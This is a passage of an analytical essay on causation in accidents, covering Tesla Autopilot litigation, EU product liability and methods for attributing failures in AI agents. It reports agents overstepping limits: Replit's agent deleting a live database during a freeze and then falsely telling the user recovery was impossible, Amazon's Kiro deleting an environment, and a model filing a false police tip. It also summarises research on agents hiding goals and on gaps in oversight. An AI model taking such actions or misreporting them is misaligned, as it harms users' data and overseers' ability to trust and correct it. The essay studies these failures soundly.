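Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. In February 2026, she upheld the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. According to Electrek's *Florida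 AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, and notes that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This confuses a party's share of the fault with how badly it behaved. A company can bear a third of the fault for a crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, or bear all of it through an honest mistake. The better argument for Tesla is that Florida law requires reckless disregard for human life for such an award. Tesla says a state appeals court found no such disregard in 2025,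 on nearly identical evidence from another Autopilot crash.

Most disputes of this kind never reach a verdict. In September 2026, Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). A settlement can compensate a family without anyone having to establish publicly what caused the death.

### The but-for test

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which the defendant's wrongful conduct or the product's defect is a cause only if the loss would not have happened without it. Many other conditions meet this test, including McGee's decision to buy a phone. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, which roughly means that the harm followed closely and foreseeably enough for liability to be fair.

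Tesla argued that McGee was the "sole but-for and proximate cause" of the crash. The but-for part is odd, because a loss can have any number of but-for causes. McGee's recklessness was certainly one, but the design could be another unless the crash was likely even with a better design. Tesla pointed out that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign, and that the plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore had conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed in any car. These points show that such crashes can happen without Autopilot, but leave open whether this one would have.

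The plaintiffs had the burden of proof, though, and their evidence about what would have happened was not strong. The best of it came from their other expert, Mary Cummings, who said that with the changes from Tesla's later recall, the system would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day, and this would probably have prevented the crash. But she conceded that it was speculative to say whether he would have used his phone while driving without Autopilot, so a careful juror could have decided either way.

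The but-for test fails when a loss has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two people start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if only one of the fires had been started, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

The same thing can happen when preventing an accident takes two steps and neither is taken. For example, a car might crash when it has no collision alarm and its inattentive driver is playing music through headphones too loudly to hear one. Neither adding an alarm nor taking off the headphones would have prevented the crash on its own, so the maker and the driver can each say that their own omission made no difference.

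Some courts get around this by asking whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the loss. Hart and Tony Honoré, and later Richard Wright, developed a more precise test, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the loss. The first fire counts as a cause because it was enough to burn the house when combined with dry timber and wind, which would not have been enough without it. An analyst using CAST has less need of such a test, because the missing alarm and the headphones are both gaps in control that need closing before the next drive.

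None of these tests can produce a figure such as 33%. If the crash would not have happened without both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design, removing either would have prevented all of it, so neither caused just a third. The jury's percentages are better understood as a judgement about fault, or how far each party fell short of what it owed other people. An engineer who reads them as a measure of how much each repair would improve safety will be misled.

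### If everyone contributed

The main objection to analyses like Leveson's is that if every level of a control structure contributed to a loss, nobody in particular has to answer for it. Ryan Conmy and colleagues discuss a version of this, Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands", in which many people shape a decision in a complex organisation and it can be difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. Machine learning makes this worse because there are more suppliers of data and components, nobody can document every decision, and developers can excuse a fault by saying that some bugs are inevitable. A company that wants to avoid liability could easily quote a systems analysis in its defence.

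A systems analysis risks excusing everyone, but more of that risk comes from vague findings than from the systems view itself. "Society and the regulator also contributed" is too vague to hold anyone responsible. "Tesla recorded 23 lockouts and let the driver restart the system each time" identifies a controller, what it knew and what it could have done. A good CAST analysis consists of findings like this, and a court could use them to decide who had failed in a duty.

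Leveson's argument is also compatible with courts continuing to assign liability. In the same slides, she lists law, the courts and insurance among the social controls that can enforce safety constraints. Damages can then be treated as a kind of control action and judged by how well they enforce those constraints. In Benavides, the damages gave Tesla a strong incentive to change something but little information about what to change. The jurors considered several theories of what was wrong with the car and its warnings, and Tesla complained that nobody could tell which one the verdict rested on.

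Tesla also says such verdicts will lead manufacturers to abandon safety features for fear of punishment when a driver misuses them. This could happen, but the plaintiffs mostly asked for tighter limits on Autopilot. They said General Motors was already selling a comparable system that worked only on approved roads.

More worryingly, liability could make companies less open with investigators if they expect plaintiffs to use what they disclose. The bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits helps prevent this, but it doesn't keep all of the NTSB's work out of litigation. Before the trial, the Benavides plaintiffs cited the NTSB's 2017 recommendations as evidence that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads was technically feasible.

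Even so, Benavides's family and Angulo had no part in designing or driving the car, so it would be hard to justify denying them compensation because several parties contributed to the crash. Leveson's advice is sound for investigators, but someone else still has to decide who should pay that compensation.

### The EU's presumption of defect

People injured by AI-enabled systems may also struggle to prove what went wrong. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own, because the two systems depend on each other in ways that are hard to see from outside.

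The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace one from 1985, is meant to address this problem. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But if proof is excessively difficult even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is at least likely. As an example of such difficulty, the preamble gives a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

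Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive's rules into national law, and the rules cover only products placed on the market after that date. Courts were therefore still applying the old rules at the start of December 2026, and will continue to apply them to older products. National courts will also decide what counts as "excessively difficult", so claimants may do better in some countries than in others.

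The directive also treats shared causes differently from the Florida court. If a defect and a third party's carelessness together injure somebody, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of it from the third party. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed all of the roughly $129 million in compensation set by the Florida jury, instead of a third of it. An injured bystander would not have to collect the other two-thirds from a driver who may not have the money. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

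A court that relies on the presumption can order a company to pay without finding out what failed. This is fair to a claimant who cannot inspect the system, but the judgment will do little to help an engineer prevent the next crash.

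## AI agents and language models as controllers

Engineers find it particularly hard to work out what went wrong when a loss involves an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's commands, for example by searching the web, editing files or changing a database. An agent can plan and carry out a long task with little supervision, which makes it a controller in Leveson's sense. Even its developer may not be able to find out why it gave a particular command.

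### How a language model controls a process

An agent works in a loop. Software gives the model text containing its instructions, the user's request and a record of the task so far. The model responds with an answer or with a command for one of its tools. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This continues until the task ends or somebody stops it.

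Such an agent can meet all four of Ashby's conditions for a controller, but its goal and process model are hard to inspect. The goal comes partly from the written instructions and partly from training, which may have rewarded finishing a task more than stopping to ask. Part of the process model is in text that an investigator can read, such as a note that a database is a test copy. The rest is implicit in the language model's weights. For instance, the language model may have picked up a tendency to treat any database with "dev" in its name as disposable, which an investigator could not look up in any file.

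An investigator cannot read a language model's control algorithm, just as with other learned models, but many language models write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning is valuable evidence, though it can leave out something that influenced the command.

In Leveson's diagrams, a controller receives commands from the level above and feedback from the process below. A language model receives both as text, so a sentence on a web page that an agent opened for information can affect the agent the same way an instruction from its operator would.

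STPA also needs some adjustment for agents. An analyst normally starts from a short list of commands, such as applying or releasing the brakes, but an agent with command-line access can issue an almost unlimited variety. The analyst therefore has to group commands by their effect, such as "irreversibly changes live data". Effects are probably a better basis for constraints than individual commands, because an engineer can block a type of effect without predicting how the agent will try to cause it.

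### One action, several explanations

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses Leveson's control loop to sort the ways people could lose control of an AI system. It covers a simple arrangement in which human controllers supervise a process that includes an AI, and leaves AI controllers and groups of interacting agents for later work. If an agent manages a database, the study therefore applies to the operators' control of the agent but not to the agent's control of the database.

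Barrett and colleagues give several reasons why an AI might not carry out a command. It may represent the purpose of the system better than its controllers do, so that obeying would be hazardous. Its designers may have trained it to pursue only some of the system's goals, or it may rank those goals differently than they intended. It may also have acquired a separate goal and comply only with commands that do not interfere with it.

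Their worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent monitors chats and flags possible bomb plots. Suppose the staff tell the agent to always flag a certain term, and it doesn't. The agent may have held back because the term produces more false alarms than the staff could review. Training may have given it too strong a preference for privacy. It may also be pursuing a goal of its own and concealing the omissions. In each case, the staff would at first see a conversation that contains the term but has no flag. Forcing the agent to flag the term might help in the privacy case, but would make the system more dangerous if the false alarms caused the staff to miss a real threat.

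These scenarios are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues don't estimate how likely each is. For most incidents today, a badly worded instruction seems a better first guess than a hidden goal. The list is still useful because it shows that "the agent ignored its instructions" describes what happened without explaining why.

Barrett and colleagues classify an AI's unwanted goal as a flaw in the human controllers' process model, because the controllers wrongly believed that the AI shared their goals. This classification is consistent with STAMP and keeps attention on people who can change something. But an analyst who records only the false belief may recommend better monitoring and forget that the model also needs retraining.

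The follow-up study *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined the higher levels of the control structure. It used public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company might supervise a coding agent that can change the company's own software. It applied STPA, FRAM and STECA, a related method for finding gaps in the early description of a system. In these documents, the study found someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could reduce it. It also found nobody responsible for several tasks, including setting the agent's access policy, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the agent.

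Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, so the gaps show only what outsiders can't check. They also question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for an agent that acts in seconds. Testing the model alone would not reveal either problem.

### The Replit deletion

Replit sells an agent that builds software from requests in plain language. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), this happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

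When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when its queries came back empty, and violated an instruction not to proceed without approval. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent produced it after the event and a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake whether or not it matches what led to the command. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, yet he recovered it. SFist (2025) reported that Replit attributed this false claim to "hallucination". Investigators should therefore check the agent's account against the logs.

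The deletion fits at least three explanations, which call for different repairs:

| Explanation | How it could have led to the deletion | How to test it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Empty query results made the database look empty or disposable | Rerun the task with a clear statement that the database is live and full | Better feedback to the agent |
| Missing instruction | The freeze had dropped out of the model's text, or its wording did not cover the command | Read the exact text that the model received before the command | Clearer or repeated instructions |
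| Unwanted goal | Training had favoured finishing tasks over obeying restrictions | See whether the agent breaks clear restrictions in unrelated tasks | Different training |

Engineers can rerun a model's task after a failure, whereas investigators of human error can't put a pilot back in the same cockpit with the same memories. With the saved text and the same version of the model, an engineer can give the model the same text a hundred times and change one sentence. Because the model's output varies between runs, the result would be a set of frequencies, and more than one explanation could turn out to be partly right. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

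Replit could make the most effective repair without that answer. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, explained that Replit's apps had used one database for both testing and live customer data. Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and Replit began separating the two kinds of data automatically. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. An attempt to delete records through that copy should fail, whatever the agent's reason.

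The main finding for Replit's designers is that the product had no constraint to keep the agent from changing live data. Somebody had stated the freeze as a constraint, but no mechanism outside the model enforced it, so its violation was a control flaw. Masad did not rely on the defence that Lemkin should not have trusted an experimental tool with live records. It would have been a poor defence for Replit, because the product itself put test and live data in the same place.

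The false claim about the rollback was a separate flaw, because it gave Lemkin wrong feedback about whether the loss was reversible. If he had accepted it, he might have lost the data for good. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Showing users the state of their backups on an ordinary screen, with no language model in between, would be a more dependable remedy.

### Kiro and the misconfigured role

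Masad accepted that his product had a serious weakness, but Amazon denied that AI was to blame for an interruption at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

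Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The fault was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It described the event as brief, said no customer had asked about it, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

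The two accounts of the December interruption conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Financial Times explained why a destructive command was given, and Amazon explained why nothing blocked it. If both are right, the interruption required both Kiro's plan and the excessive permissions, so each is a cause under the but-for test, and "user error, not AI" is a false choice.

Amazon's best point is that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But a permission that is tolerable for a person may be too broad for an agent. An engineer asked to repair a cost-tracking tool would probably hesitate before deleting its whole environment, and might ask a colleague. If whoever set up the role was counting on that hesitation, they were wrong about who would use it. Nobody outside Amazon can check this, because the company never published its internal report on the cause, according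 to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Amazon's repairs also went beyond the role to include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would catch a bad change even from someone with the correct permissions. This suggests that its engineers saw a weakness in how people supervised changes, as well as one wrong setting. A senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent resolve problems without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Anonymous employees may have grievances, while Amazon sells agents like Kiro and has an interest in clearing them of blame.

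The argument resumed in March 2026 over several outages of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting the document was prepared for. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or protected a product. Either way, staff are unlikely to fix a factor that their review no longer mentions.

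Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". But it also said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. These statements are consistent only if "the cause" means whatever allowed the engineer's mistake to spread so widely. A CAST analyst would include that factor but also ask why nobody had updated the wiki, whether the tool could detect how old a page was, and what reason the engineer had to doubt the advice.

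### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that in July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The same three explanations could apply to this action. The model may have treated a real website as part of an exercise, it may have had no instruction against contacting real services, or its training may have favoured completing whatever form was in front of it. The delay is easier to attribute, because Anthropic needed feedback about what its model was doing outside the company, and that feedback came far too late to stop a second tip. This was a control flaw whatever led the model to submit the first tip. The two months include both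 detection and reporting, so it is unclear how much of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew.

Macrae's argument about how fast Uber learned from its test cars applies here too. The harm in Philadelphia was small, but a monitoring process that misses a mildly harmful action for weeks could miss a dangerous one for just as long.

### Finding the responsible step

Engineers who build multi-agent systems face a more routine version of this problem. When a system gives a wrong answer, someone has to read a long log to find out which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this instead. They collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, naming one responsible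 agent and one decisive step for each failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same agent and step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or it repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Averaged over their four test conditions, the results were:

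| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent responsible for a failure, but this method was worse than guessing at finding the step where the error occurred. The best result for steps was slightly better than chance. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell close to zero. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. For one hand-built system with five agents, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, which may be enough for a developer to know where to start.

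GPT-4o is an old model and current ones are far more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do today. Newer methods also give the model more help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes one called AgentRx, in which a language model writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. The system checks every step against them and passes the list of violations to a second stage, which makes the judgement. This is similar in spirit to STAMP, but if the model writes a sensible constraint that nobody had given the agents, the check will record a violation by an agent when it should record that the designers left the constraint out.

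Even with more capable models, it will still be hard to decide which error a failure should be attributed to. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and where several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties. They also assume that the actions after the corrected error are adjusted to be correct. Taken literally, this assumption makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even a harmless one, because a run with no mistakes should succeed. In practice, the experts read the logs and picked the errors they thought most serious, so the labels depend more on their judgement than on the definition.

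Other researchers define the target differently. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the final symptom, the step at which the failure becomes observable. When a step is corrected, the later steps follow from the correction but need not be correct themselves. If two independent mistakes would each have ruined the task, correcting one is not enough, so neither is decisive, as in the problem of the two fires. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the target as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure.

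An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Three agents are clearing out old records:

- At step 3, the first agent reads an outdated page and reports that a database is a test copy.
- At step 6, the second agent approves the plan without checking.
- At step 9, the third agent deletes the database, which has no backup.
- At step 12, the user finds that live records are missing.

The failure becomes visible at step 12. Zhang and colleagues' rule attributes it to step 3, because a correct report there would have saved the data. The test of inevitability attributes it to step 9, because until then somebody could still have checked. A developer following Zhang and colleagues' rule would improve the first agent's reading, while one following the test of inevitability would restrict the third agent's ability to delete. The second repair looks better, since it would also protect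 the data from other false reports.

### Causes outside the log

None of these rules can select the lack of a backup or the decision to give the third agent access to live data, because neither is a step in the log. An automated method that must name an agent and a step will always name an agent, just as an investigator using the domino model will always find an unsafe act. The method can do better than finding the first visible error, but it can search only what the log records.

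Some recent work relaxes the requirement to attribute a failure to a single source. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents in the same run, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers could extend the usual formula to chains of interacting causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also scores the reasons a model gives for a failure and the action it proposes instead. Another language model, GPT-5.1, assigns these scores, and two alternative judges ranked the tested models in much the same order. This agreement supports the ranking, but all three judges are language models and could overlook the same problems.

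Taxonomies of agent failure can cover a wider range of causes than methods that look for a faulty step. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from 2025. Its developers studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The annotators reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reports that the taxonomy now covers over 1,600 runs, and that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by individual models.

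MAST's groups correspond roughly to parts of Leveson's classification. Poor specification is often a missing constraint, misalignment between agents is a failure of coordination, and inadequate checking is a lack of feedback. MAST has no obvious category for a wrong assumption about the environment, perhaps because benchmark tasks rarely change once written. A developer can therefore use MAST to trace a failure to the system's design, but not to the managers who decided how to use the system. A label such as "poor specification" also does not explain why the specification was poor.

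Researchers often build such taxonomies from failed runs alone. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses only failed runs because it studies how failures develop over several rounds of discussion. It allows several labels per run, since causes can interact. But if agents also misunderstand one another in half of their successful runs, a misunderstanding in a failed run is weak evidence of what caused the failure. Researchers would have to label successful runs as well to learn how often misunderstandings occur in them.

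In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the causes of incidents into system factors, such as the training data; contextual factors, such as malicious text the agent came across; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident reports usually lack the most useful material, such as the agent's written reasoning and browsing history, because it may be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to keep these records and give them to investigators on request.

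With those records, an investigator could probably rule out some of the explanations for the Replit deletion. For instance, if the freeze instruction was still in the model's text just before the command, the deletion did not happen because the instruction had dropped out. The Kiro case would also require a record of who set up the role, which users they had in mind, and whether anyone reviewed the role when engineers began giving agents the same permissions as themselves.

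## Whether analysts reach the same causes

Two investigators with complete records can still attribute the same loss to different causes. If they used the same method, the findings depend partly on who did the analysis. Researchers have measured how often this happens for several methods, and one of their tests used the Tempe crash.

### Reliability and validity

A method of accident analysis is reliable if repeated analyses of the same accident give the same result. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different analysts, and intra-rater reliability is one analyst's agreement with their own earlier analysis. A method is valid if the causes analysts find with it are the right ones.

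A method can be reliable without being valid. Ten investigators trained to look for careless operators would agree almost perfectly, and could all be wrong. Poor agreement usually suggests poor validity, since analysts who contradict each other can't all be right. But two analysts who list different causes may each have found some of the correct ones.

Validity is harder to test because nobody has a complete list of an accident's true causes. Researchers therefore usually compare analysts' results with an expert's analysis. This shows whether ordinary practitioners can reproduce the expert's work, including any errors.

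In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode encountered this problem with a method for finding risks before an accident. Participants listed risks that were missing from the reference analysis, and these were scored as false alarms. Subject experts who reviewed them found that some might be credible risks.

### Four analyses of the Sewol disaster

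The South Korean ferry Sewol capsized in April 2014, killing about 300 people. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the disaster by different researchers. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. The overlap between analyses using different methods was as low as 8%.

Filho and colleagues suggest that a more structured method like STAMP helps analysts agree. This is plausible, but each of the first two figures comes from a single pair of studies, and nobody controlled which sources the four teams read or how much detail they recorded. The 8% may also partly reflect differences in wording. If one analyst writes that the crew overloaded the ship and another writes that the inspector did not enforce the load limit, somebody has to judge whether these are the same cause.

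The comparison uses overlap between the two methods as a measure of validity. That term seems too strong, because two methods could agree and both be wrong.

### A controlled test on the Tempe crash

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. They recruited 30 people who worked in safety or human factors and held two rounds of workshops in Queensland, four weeks apart. Participants learned three methods: AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, a newer method built on a network of the tasks in a system. They practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, then analysed the Uber crash individually, with an hour for each method.

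The researchers supplied the contributory factors, so participants did not have to find causes themselves. For AcciMap, participants placed 37 factors on the method's eight levels and drew links between the factors. For STAMP-CAST, they received 17 factors and a finished control structure with 14 controls and feedback channels. They matched each factor to a control or feedback channel, then classified it as a type of control or feedback failure. The AcciNet exercise was similar, with 35 factors and 19 tasks.

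The researchers scored agreement using signal detection theory, which treats one analyst's answers as predictions of another's. Suppose Ann and Ben each assign the same ten factors to the eight levels, and they agree on six. Each agreement counts as one hit and seven correct rejections, because neither chose the other seven levels. Each disagreement counts as one false alarm (the level only Ann chose), one miss (the level only Ben chose) and six correct rejections. The totals are 6 hits, 4 misses, 4 false alarms and 66 correct rejections.

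The hit rate is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses, here 0.6. It ignores false alarms and correct rejections, so the researchers also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four totals:

(H × C − F × M) ÷ √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

H, M, F and C stand for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Ann and Ben would score 0.54.

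For the comparison between analysts, the researchers selected ten of the more experienced participants and compared everyone's second analysis with everyone else's. These were the results:

| Method | Hit rate for placing factors | Hit rate for linking or classifying them | Correlation between analysts | Correlation with own analysis four weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
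| AcciNet | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The researchers wanted a hit rate above 0.8, and no method came close. STAMP-CAST clearly did best on agreement between analysts. This reverses the impression from the RAC Foundation study, in which Stanton and two colleagues reported some evidence of reliability for AcciMap and none for STAMP-CAST. All three also worked on the new test, so they are unlikely to have biased it towards their earlier recommendation.

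STAMP-CAST may have scored higher partly because its participants had fewer factors to place and were given a ready-made diagram, while AcciMap's participants had to decide which of 37 factors influenced which others. Hulme and colleagues say that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structures or investigated the crash themselves. The scores therefore probably overstate how much analysts would agree in real investigations, where finding the causes is most of the work.

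Oddly, analysts matched one another's STAMP-CAST classifications more often (0.56) than participants matched their own from four weeks earlier (0.43). The analysts behind the first figure were experienced and had a second round of training, which may explain the difference. If so, better training would help, but participants' low agreement with their own earlier classifications still suggests that many people find the categories unclear.

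Sorting causes into missing constraints, control flaws and wrong environmental assumptions should be easier than applying Leveson's longer list, but these results suggest that competent analysts will still disagree fairly often. For example, they could classify the Uber software's assumption about crosswalks differently.

### Training, and the higher levels

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, had already used the same procedure to test validity. They compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis and found a weak to moderate correlation for all three methods, which they judged unsatisfactory. Most participants in the later test had little experience of the methods, and only two of the 30 rated their knowledge of STAMP-CAST as medium or high, so a day's training may not have been enough.

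Some evidence for this comes from Britain, where the RAC Foundation had adopted AcciMap for its trial of road crash investigation. Stanton (2022), in *Road Collision Investigation Project*, reports that he trained the trial's investigators in two sessions about three months apart, with support in between. The median correlations of their analyses with their own earlier work and with an expert's were both above 0.8. These results are encouraging, but they come from only a handful of investigators. The expert was also Stanton himself, so the agreement with him mainly shows that the investigators had learned to analyse crashes the way he did.

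Analysts may find it particularly hard to agree about the role of organisations in an accident. Igene, Johnson and Long (2021), in *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, describe a workshop for patient safety staff in Scotland. Three teams analysed the same case and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. They agreed more about the people and equipment closest to the harm than about the organisations above them. This matters for STAMP and AcciMap because both direct analysts towards those higher levels, where there is usually less direct evidence of what influenced what.

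The results for STPA, which analysts use before an accident, are similar. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) compared STPA with two methods that look for risks in networks of tasks. Participants identified the most risks with STPA. But with all three methods, they agreed only weakly to moderately with their own earlier analyses and with an expert, and the level of agreement did not differ significantly between methods.

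### Guessing causes from press reports

Federal investigators examined the Tempe crash, but most AI incidents have only news coverage. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) describes the main public collection, the AI Incident Database, which covers situations in which AI caused real harm or nearly did. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

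The database keeps several reports on an incident partly because they may conflict. Its early entry for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had 18 reports, since people disagreed about how much technology or human factors were to blame. Organisations can also attach their own classifications without having to agree on one.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the classification that deals most directly with causes. It records a system's goal, the methods its makers used, and the technical causes of its failure. In one example, software mistranslated a social media post saying "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. The goal, translation, is obvious from the news reports. The annotator looks up earlier translation incidents to infer which methods the software probably used, then uses the goal, those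 methods, and expert knowledge to infer what probably went wrong.

Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that exact causes are "seldom known by outsiders". Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 49% of labels were marked "known", but that figure includes goals, which are nearly always known. Assuming every goal was known, only about 39% of the labels for methods and causes were marked "known".

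Inferring causes from earlier incidents is also risky. If annotators guess wrongly about the first few translation failures, later annotators may repeat the guess, and the database will appear to contain a pattern. The list also includes only technical causes, so annotators cannot use it to record why police acted on a machine translation.

Even more detailed technical labels can hide important differences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell and colleagues) points out that a database might give two vehicle collisions the same harm and the same technical cause, although one involved detecting that another vehicle was braking and the other involved understanding a stop sign. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of the database's classifications to all of its incidents. A chart of the most common causes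 of AI failure may therefore describe only the incidents that someone has labelled.

### Agreement about AI incidents

A few recent studies measure whether people label AI incidents consistently. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and checks agreement on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system failed. One would expect this if reports describe the harm and leave readers to infer the cause.

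Engineers who label failures in services they understand can agree much more closely. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) assigned each of 156 failures in services that run AI models to one of four groups of root causes. When raters labelled 31 of them again, the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, almost the same as for the MAST taxonomy of agent failures. The raters had refined their rulebook after a trial run and had only four broad groups to choose from, which are easier to agree on than detailed ones but give less information about what to repair.

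Analysts can also agree perfectly, but that doesn't necessarily mean their labels are right. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an outside engineer independently labelled 20 incidents and agreed on every one. In two cases involving invented legal advice or citations, both chose the label for the legal consequence, though another label fitted the mechanism. In a borderline Waymo case, both followed the cause named in the description, so if the description was wrong, both labels were wrong too.

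Language models could label the whole database cheaply, and they can agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compared a model with two human annotators at classifying how organisations responded to incidents. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of labels, the two people scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. But causes are harder to see from outside than responses, and a model working from the same news story as a person also lacks access to the company's logs.

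### What the EU's AI Act asks about causes

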